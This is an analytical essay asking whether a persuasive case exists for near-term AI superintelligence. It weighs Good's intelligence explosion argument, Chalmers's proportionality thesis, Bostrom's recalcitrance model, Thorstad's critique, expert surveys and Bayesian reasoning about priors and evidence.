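# Has a convincing case been made that AI could soon become superintelligent?

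## What the claim is and what would make a case for it persuasive

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about it since the 1960s, mostly as a distant prospect. Some people who build AI now expect it, or something close to it, within years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on how uncertain such dates are, treats Amodei and Erdil as good examples of the short and the long view.

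Part of the distance between them is a matter of words, since being smarter than almost everyone and automating remote work are different milestones.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and skill in one field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and Müller and Bostrom (2016) use that wording in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, counts neither as a superintelligence because each works in a single field. A superintelligence doesn't have to beat humans at everything, however. Yudkowsky gives the example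 of tic-tac-toe in *Superintelligent*, since no player can do better than play perfectly.

Human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about how capable it must be. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists competing definitions, including OpenAI's, which requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI had also agreed with Microsoft that AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

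Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. The philosopher David Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A forecast of superintelligence by 2035 could be right under Bostrom's definition but wrong under either of these. Forethought's essay compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Climbers cannot say at which step they entered it, but they all later agree that they are above it. The terms are similarly useful for describing AI that is far from a threshold, and less useful for AI that is near one.

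### Three claims in one

People who expect superintelligence soon usually believe that AI will automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and that it will all happen within years or at most a couple of decades. They expect automation to have this effect through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which in turn help design even better ones. If this process made AI's abilities grow very rapidly, the result would be an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965.

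The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view into similar parts and adds a claim about how fast society would then change. He also separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, so a sceptic such as Williams can accept that AI is on its way to doing AI research and still expect the process to be slow and its results uneven.

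Any of the three beliefs can be true while another is false. AI might take over AI research without progress speeding up, because the remaining problems could get harder as fast as AI got better at solving them. Or the leap might happen as its proponents describe, but not until 2090. Müller and Bostrom asked about the steps separately in 2012 and 2013. Their 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. If such machines existed, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty, so the answer depends heavily on what "quickly" means. Those opinions are old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

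A case that depends on several claims can also be improbable even if each claim is plausible. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research within fifteen years, and a 50% chance that, if it does, superintelligence will follow within the same period. This implies a 30% chance that both will happen. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to superintelligence: continued growth in computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, and large groups of human-level AIs working together. Since one of these might succeed instead, 30% would be this person's minimum for superintelligence within fifteen years.

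### From possible to likely by a date

Showing that superintelligence is possible only requires showing that nothing in physics or logic forbids it. The usual evidence is the human brain, a physical object that thinks. But no single brain does every task as well as the brain best suited to it, so one brain does not prove that a machine could match the best brain at every task for the cost of one brain (AI Impacts, 2022).

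In a plausible case, nobody knows any of the premises to be false, so nobody can simply dismiss the conclusion, though they can still think it improbable. A persuasive case should lead an informed person who starts unconvinced to think the conclusion likely. A conclusion is likely when its probability is above one half, and likely by a certain date when the probability that it comes true by then is above one half.

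The 2024 essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* shows how much these can differ. The essay points out that AI systems kept reaching human scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them, and that engineers had many ways to keep improving them. If training text ran out, they could use video, and then AI-generated data. Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second. The supercomputers of 2024 managed 10<sup>18</sup>, which falls inside that range, and the physical limit seems to be near 10<sup>48</sup> per kilogram of computer. All of this supports the title's claim that superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s.

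In a footnote, the author puts the odds at 50% for human-level AI by 2029 and 50% for superintelligence by 2032, which presumably makes superintelligence in the 2020s less likely than not. The author admits in the closing notes that the method was to look at trends, think about the question and arrive at "this seems very possible". A reader who accepts every step has good reason to stop dismissing the idea, but much less reason to settle on 50% rather than, say, 15%.

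Writers sometimes combine a claim about what is possible with one about what is likely. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. It would be a mistake to quote the first claim as a forecast. Some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, go further and call the transformation inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, separate them from those who call it only likely, and argue that the claim of inevitability carries a much heavier burden. They also distinguish sceptics who dispute the predicted rate of progress from those who doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

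Reducing even a careful forecast to a single year hides its uncertainty. Forethought gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

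### Priors and evidence

How far an argument should move people depends on where they start. A person's credence in a claim is the probability that he or she gives to it, and a prior is the credence held before the evidence in question. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, leads from the prior to the new credence. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

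The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

An AI system might, next year, carry out a long research project from start to finish without help. If, for illustration, the chance of this is 50% if superintelligence will arrive within fifteen years and 5% if it won't, the ratio of the two probabilities is 10.

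If a result multiplies the odds of superintelligence within fifteen years by 10, a reader who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, moves to odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. A reader who starts at 20%, or 1 to 4, moves to 10 to 4, a probability of 10/14, or about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but only the second now thinks superintelligence in that period is likely.

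"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" has an exact meaning. Evidence makes a claim more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is larger than the prior odds against the claim. A reader who starts at 20% needs a ratio above 4, while one who starts at 1% needs a ratio above 99. A result that is 50% likely if the claim is true and 5% likely if it is false has a ratio of 10. If the result were certain when the claim is true, the ratio would only double, to 20. If it were instead 0.5% likely when the claim is false, the ratio would be 100, and the reader who started at 1% would end just above 50%. A sceptic should therefore be persuaded by a result that would be very surprising if the claim were false, and how confidently proponents expected it matters much less.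 The ratios of independent results multiply, so moderate evidence can add up, but two benchmarks that rise for the same reason count for little more than one.

Evidence this strong may be more common than it seems. The essay *strong evidence is common* suggests that about an hour of practice estimating probabilities might give a person 50-to-1 evidence that they are much less overconfident than average.

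It is less clear whether the claim that superintelligence could come soon is extraordinary at all. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan in 1979, and Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it to David Hume's essay on miracles. On Deming's reading of Hume, a claim is extraordinary only if a mass of observations directly contradicts it, not merely because it is new. Superintelligence within fifteen years would be merely new by that standard, since nobody has watched a long series of human-level AIs fail to improve themselves. It may still deserve a low prior because, as Williams argues, it would bring the largest and fastest transformation in human history, and crazy things rarely happen.

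Much of the disagreement is about this starting point. *The basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that reasonable uncertainty allows superintelligence at least a 1% chance within five years. A reply to the post puts the prior for any single decade at far less than 1%. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky reports a more systematic estimate from Open Philanthropy, the funder he then helped to run. It uses only how long and how hard people had tried to build AGI and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The effort began around 1956, so the coming decades hold a large share of all the work ever done on the problem, and success in them is less improbable than it would be after thousands of years of failure. The analysis gives AGI by 2036 a chance of between 1% and 18%, with a best guess of 8%. The two readers' priors are thus close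 to the ends of a range that someone has tried to justify, though a prior for superintelligence should be somewhat lower than one for AGI. Someone who started at 8% would come out of the imagined research project at about 47%.

We can also test whether a stated prior is sincere. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by the probability of each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, infers that someone at 1% should see a less than 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. A sceptic who says 1% but thinks the next few years of AI will probably change his mind already believes more than 1%.

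### Six questions to ask of any case

The same six questions apply to arguments for superintelligence soon and, with small changes, to arguments against it.

1. Is the claim defined and dated? A forecast without a date can never fail, and supporters of a vague one can declare it fulfilled whenever they like.

2. Are its premises measured? Some of them are. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these make roughly 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10. For recursive self-improvement, by contrast, they find no historical precedent to which anyone could fit a forecast. An argument that needs both premises is no stronger than the one that somebody had to guess.

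3. Does what is measured bear on broad ability? In November 2026, as Williams reports, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. How much such a feat implies about running a hospital or choosing which experiment to do next is a separate matter, and superintelligence requires all of these. Growth in computing power raises the same difficulty, because ability might grow in proportion to it or might gain only a fixed step each time it multiplies.

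4. Does the growth model allow for diminishing returns and bottlenecks? A bottleneck is an input that limits overall progress however plentiful the others become, such as the time that experiments take. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that arguments for runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. It does not follow that every curve soon flattens. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72%; in the United States it has since passed 90%. A good model gives reasons for where the bend comes.

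5. Has the case made predictions that could have failed? A correct prediction counts for much only if the rival view made it improbable. The 2024 essay gave AI more than an 80% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2026, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. But a prediction market already put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at about 75% when the essay appeared, so the success did little to separate its author from anyone else.

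6. Can outsiders check the evidence? Deming calls repeatability essential to science, and quotes Francis Bacon, who described how he had made each experiment so that others could look for errors. Much of the best evidence about AI sits inside the companies that sell it. Outsiders can estimate some quantities only indirectly, including how fast the leading laboratories' algorithms improve. A company might report rapid progress whether or not superintelligence was near, and so a report that nobody else can check has a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

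## The intelligence explosion argument from Good to Bostrom, and Thorstad's critique

The best-known argument for superintelligence needs almost no facts about computers. I. J. Good published it in 1965, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the central passage and fills in the reasoning. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The argument then runs:

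1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.
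6. If each machine does what it can, the series leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

The first three steps follow from the definition and are hard to dispute. The later steps are weaker, because machines could keep improving without ever improving much. If each gain is half the one before, capability could rise from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on without ever reaching 2. The argument also doesn't specify how long each step takes, so each machine might need a century to design the next. Good also assumes, without arguing for it, that someone will build the first ultraintelligent machine.

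The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added a timescale to the argument in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work. Once AIs do this work, and run on the computers they design, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when the lengths of the generations add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up to infinity. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics forbid infinite growth. But superintelligence requires only a finite gain, so a process that fails this condition could still produce it.

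### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers restates Good's argument in three stages. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ if it is a superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise has the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

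For the first premise, he points out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could in principle copy in software, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are hard to extend to greater intelligence. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to turn it into a method for making geniuses, and a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. People can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms, however. Progress in AI has since supported this premise, as developers built today's leading systems by machine learning and have kept improving them with better algorithms and more computing power.

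The explosion happens in the third premise, the step from AI+ to AI++. This step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence grows by some proportion, the ability to design intelligent systems grows by at least as much. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, running 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every machine can still build a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

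Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one class of systems, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also does not need to assume that there is a single quantity called intelligence. He can use any ability that increases the capacity to create systems with more of that ability, and programming is a natural candidate. But an explosion in programming ability would amount to superintelligence only if other abilities, such as scientific judgement, grew along with it.

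In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers describes a parody offered by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley, and calls it worth reflecting on. Suppose a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. Its defenders also have to show that designing AI differs from teaching in a way that would allow an explosion.

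### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, turns the question into one about two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, or in other words how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Then:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

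He calls the equation "merely qualitative", because nobody has units for its terms, but it does show what an explosion requires. Recalcitrance can rise as designers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. In his example of a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges are easy to find, the next pieces are harder, and the last ones are easier again because few places remain.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A system's intelligence starts at 1 and recalcitrance starts at 2. The system supplies all the effort that goes into improving it, so optimization power always equals its intelligence. If the gain is calculated once a year, the system gains 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in the first year.

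If recalcitrance stays at 2, the gain is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 in the second year and 2.25 ÷ 2 = 1.125 in the third, and the gains keep growing. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it is 3 after one year, and the second gain is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, the same as the first. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, it is 4.5 after one year, and the second gain falls to 1.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.33.

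| Year | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises with intelligence | Recalcitrance rises with its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

The system in the last column designs its own successors throughout and becomes more capable every year, but it gains only 0.15 in the tenth year. If recalcitrance rose more steeply, its progress would almost stop. All three systems look the same after one year, so early success at self-improvement is weak evidence of which one we have.

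Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derives the first two patterns algebraically. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, while recalcitrance that rises in step with intelligence gives at most linear growth. He wrongly complains that Bostrom never mentions the second possibility. On the page after his equation, Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first and that recalcitrance then increases. Benthall does show how strongly growth depends on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured.

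Bostrom nevertheless concludes that the change, once it begins, "will likely be explosive". He thinks the takeoff is more likely to be fast (minutes, hours or days) or moderate (months or years) than slow (decades). Constant recalcitrance doesn't guarantee a fast or moderate takeoff. As Thorstad points out, a quantity that grows exponentially at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In Bostrom's most dramatic model, recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

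### Thorstad's five grounds

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude more intelligent.

Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind has a low prior probability, so its defenders need strong evidence. Extrapolating from accelerating growth can give badly wrong predictions, as it did for world population. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model fitted to the earlier acceleration predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The example is a good reason not to extend a curve without knowing what drives it. It is weaker as an argument about AI, because population stopped accelerating when people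 chose to have fewer children, and it is unclear whether anything similar would happen to AI research.

Thorstad answers that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad allows that replacing human researchers with AIs might help a little, because AIs can hold more knowledge, but the easy ideas would still be gone.

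His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, which estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling on schedule only because the industry was putting in eighteen times as much research effort by 2014.

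Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much the chips improved in the meantime. One doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21 or 22 doublings, which multiply the number of transistors about three million times. An eighteenfold increase in effort over that period means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research, and each doubling of the chips had doubled the research effort, effort would have grown by 100% per doubling and difficulty by 14%, so the doublings would have come faster and faster. The figures from Bloom and his co-authors therefore show that ideas were getting harder to find, but not that a process which supplied its own researchers would slow down. Later economic models turn this comparison into a condition that people can try to measure.

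Doubling computing power does not guarantee twice as much research. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues showing that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

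Whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo rating system, used for chess and Go, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither description is the single correct one. Chalmers had already noted that his own argument could fail on a logarithmic measure of intelligence but succeed on a different measure.

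A more useful question is how much research a given amount of computing power can do. Chalmers had already argued before this criticism that AI could gain a great deal from speed and numbers even if each system were hardly more intelligent than its predecessor. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Twice as many chips can also run twice as many copies of an AI that does research. His argument is a good answer to the point about intelligence and hardware, provided that such AIs exist to copy and that more of them get proportionately more done.

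The second condition concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. For example, if an AI project takes nine months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for an experiment to run, even a million programmers would still have to wait that month. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

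Thorstad goes too far when he writes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. In his own arithmetic, the bottleneck limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. Ten years of AI progress in one year would fall well short of Bostrom's 18-month model, but it would still be an upheaval. The objection does, however, seriously weaken any forecast that counts AI workers and leaves out what they have to wait for.

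Thorstad's last argument is that every route to better AI eventually meets physical and financial limits. Chips use so much energy that they are hard to keep cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nobody in the debate denies this. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring human brains close to the limit. The limit would have to be low to stop AI short of superintelligence, and the difficulty of shrinking transistors doesn't show that it is.

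Benthall looks for a lower ceiling in prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can improve its calculations only until they are exact, and can speed them up only to the limit of its hardware. It cannot reason its way to better starting assumptions, and it must interact with the world to get more data. He infers that self-improvement through algorithms alone cannot produce an explosion. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replies to arguments of this kind that a limit on prediction does not mean people are near it. The best amateurs in a large forecasting tournament predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead, so most people have room to improve, and AI may have more. Sotala claims only that an AI becoming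 a dominant actor within days or weeks is within "the range of plausibility", and his evidence supports no more than that.

### One example and several scenarios

Thorstad also argues that Chalmers and Bostrom offer too little support for the growth they predict. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers infers that a slightly better designer can produce a much better product.

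Thorstad objects that this evidence covers only one point in a long process, while the thesis must hold throughout. That point is also unusually favourable, because Turing worked when computing was new and nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can agree that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

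This criticism succeeds. A proportionality thesis that covers only 49 steps of 10% still needs evidence about more than one step, and nearly all of those steps lie above human level, where we have no observations. In 2012, Chalmers himself called the thesis the key issue, said that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it, and regretted that none of his commentators had examined it. He had no "knockdown argument" for either the thesis or the possibility of AI++. He did have a sense that the space of possible minds is vast and that a mind can reach a promising region of it in a leap as well as in small steps. That makes an early halt less likely, but it isn't evidence of how large the gains would be.

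Bostrom has more examples. He describes five ways in which recalcitrance might turn out to be low:

- After the first successful copy of a human brain in software, programmers could quickly find improvements, for instance by increasing the number of neurons in one region.
- An AI that reads as well as a ten-year-old child, but far faster, could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
- Developers could run an AI on more or faster hardware.
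- If one missing insight is all that holds AI back, the system that finally includes it might leap straight past human level.
- An AI's general reasoning might improve unnoticed for years while it relied on specialized methods, and then suddenly take over.

The first three seem reasonable to Thorstad as descriptions of how AI might develop, but he objects that Bostrom has "over-interpreted" them, since a burst of improvement need not be large or long enough to end in superintelligence. He thinks the other two just restate the hope behind the whole hypothesis, because Bostrom gives no evidence that a single insight is missing or that any hidden ability is about to take over.

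Language models have since provided a rough test of the library example, which depended on AI reaching human level without having read what people have written. Developers trained these models on enormous amounts of text from the start, and the models gained their abilities along the way. Most of the benefit of reading came before human-level AI and cannot come again after it. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, had similarly argued that unused hardware and unread text provide one-off gains, and that AI had probably used up both.

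Bostrom's model of infinite growth at 18 months supposes that a roughly constant amount of human effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and better software. If so, each unit of effort achieves more as the systems get better, and recalcitrance falls in proportion. Once the AI adds its own effort, growth becomes faster than exponential. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, as Bloom and his co-authors found, and that a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence. Both corrections are right, but the second matters more. Effort rose eighteenfold while the number of transistors rose three-million-fold, which is a small departure from constant effort and by itself would only delay the explosion in the model. Whether the explosion happens at all depends almost entirely on how much extra research the extra hardware can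 do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to an earlier critic, points out that Bostrom offered his equations "for illustration only" and said that real growth would slow near the physical limits of computing. This shows that he did not believe in infinite intelligence, but it also means the equations are not evidence for his judgement that a slow takeoff is improbable. To support that judgement, he needed to show that recalcitrance will probably be low, and his scenarios show only that it might be. None of these replies answers Thorstad directly, since they all appeared before his paper.

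Good's argument and later versions of it are therefore plausible, since nobody knows the proportionality thesis to be false for the relevant systems, but they aren't persuasive, because nobody who made them had measured whether it is true. Thorstad also claims more than his evidence supports. He thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but an unproved growth assumption may still be correct.

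### Where the dates come from

The argument doesn't establish when an intelligence explosion might happen, because it starts from a machine that can design AI better than people can and doesn't address how long people will take to build one. People who accepted roughly the same argument have given very different dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers collects later estimates, including greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and a 1996 prediction of 2021 from Yudkowsky, who later withdrew it. Chalmers himself reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

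Bostrom writes in his preface that his argument does not require AI to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and that nobody can predict the timing with any precision. He concluded from surveys of experts, as Fisher and Severini recount, that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century, perhaps considerably sooner, and that superintelligence might follow soon afterwards.

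One of the surveys was his own with Müller, which gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of machines that can do most human professions. Müller and Bostrom called this "high-level machine intelligence". They wrote to 549 people in four groups, of whom 31% replied, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median year for a 10% chance was 2022, and for a 90% chance 2075. The median answers on this milestone, and on the further step to superintelligence, differed by group:

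| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years of it | Within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |

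Someone who held both median views of the most-cited authors would see a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it. That implies at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080, which is well worth worrying about but far from a forecast that it will come soon. Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff, lasting anywhere from minutes to years. The median respondent in every group saw at most a 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of the first milestone, so the survey gives little support to the faster part of that range.

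Müller and Bostrom did not claim much for the dates, noting that predictions about AI have often been wrong and tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever they are made. Their aim was to "gauge the perception" among experts. They also worried that people who found the subject misguided would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more responses, too few to show whether non-response had skewed the results.

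An earlier poll that they cite shows how much the choice of respondents matters. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of respondents thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that it would never happen. That question set a higher bar, which must explain part of the difference, but researchers in a field rarely change their views that much in six years.

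Fisher and Severini make two criticisms of the survey. First, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the same people who ran the survey, and people who answer a survey on the arrival of human-level AI probably already take the idea seriously. Second, singularity thinking had spread through the AI community since the 1980s, partly through the writings of Vinge and Kurzweil. Bostrom rejected their arguments and relied on expert opinion instead, but those arguments may have shaped the experts' opinions, in which case the survey makes the old reasoning look more respectable without replacing it.

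The group results support part of this. The most-cited authors, who were not selected for attending a conference, put even odds on human-level AI only ten years later than the enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence did, so selection cannot explain most of the estimate for that milestone. The enthusiasts gave a 90% chance of moving from there to superintelligence within thirty years, and the most-cited authors gave 50%. Good's argument would have influenced this part of the forecast most, because in 2012 respondents had nothing else to base an estimate on. Nobody has shown how they reached their numbers, but to the extent that they relied on the intelligence explosion argument, citing the survey in support of that argument counts the same reasoning twice.

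## Objections of principle from Hattiangadi and Pinker

Thorstad asked defenders of the intelligence explosion for better evidence. In autumn 2026, two other sceptics made more basic objections. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said there is no rational basis for expecting AI to become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody knows how a machine would achieve this. The psychologist Steven Pinker said people who expect superintelligence have misunderstood what intelligence is. If either objection held, there would be little point in examining trends and measurements.

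### No known method

Hattiangadi spoke in a short video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. Her colleague there, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her at length. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that AI will be smarter than people by 2030 depends on machines soon being able to build machines smarter than themselves.
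2. Nobody can state exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than people.
3. This is because people don't know how to build such a machine either. If they did, they would already have done it.
4. If nobody can state how machines would do something, it is pure speculation that they will soon do it.
5. Pure speculation gives no rational basis for concern.
6. There is therefore no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than people.

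Hattiangadi doesn't spell out premises 4 and 5 as general rules, but she needs something like them to reach the conclusion.

Häggström finds Hattiangadi's conclusion ambiguous. She could mean that the probability of such AI by 2030 is insignificant, or that we should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. A milder reading is that proponents have given no evidence, which would leave the probability open. In an earlier dispute over the intelligence explosion, Häggström (2013) warned against conflating such claims. His opponent held that the subject was not scientific and that an explosion was very unlikely, and Häggström replied that neither claim immediately implies the other. For example, nobody can test whether there are boulders on planets in other galaxies, but there almost certainly are.

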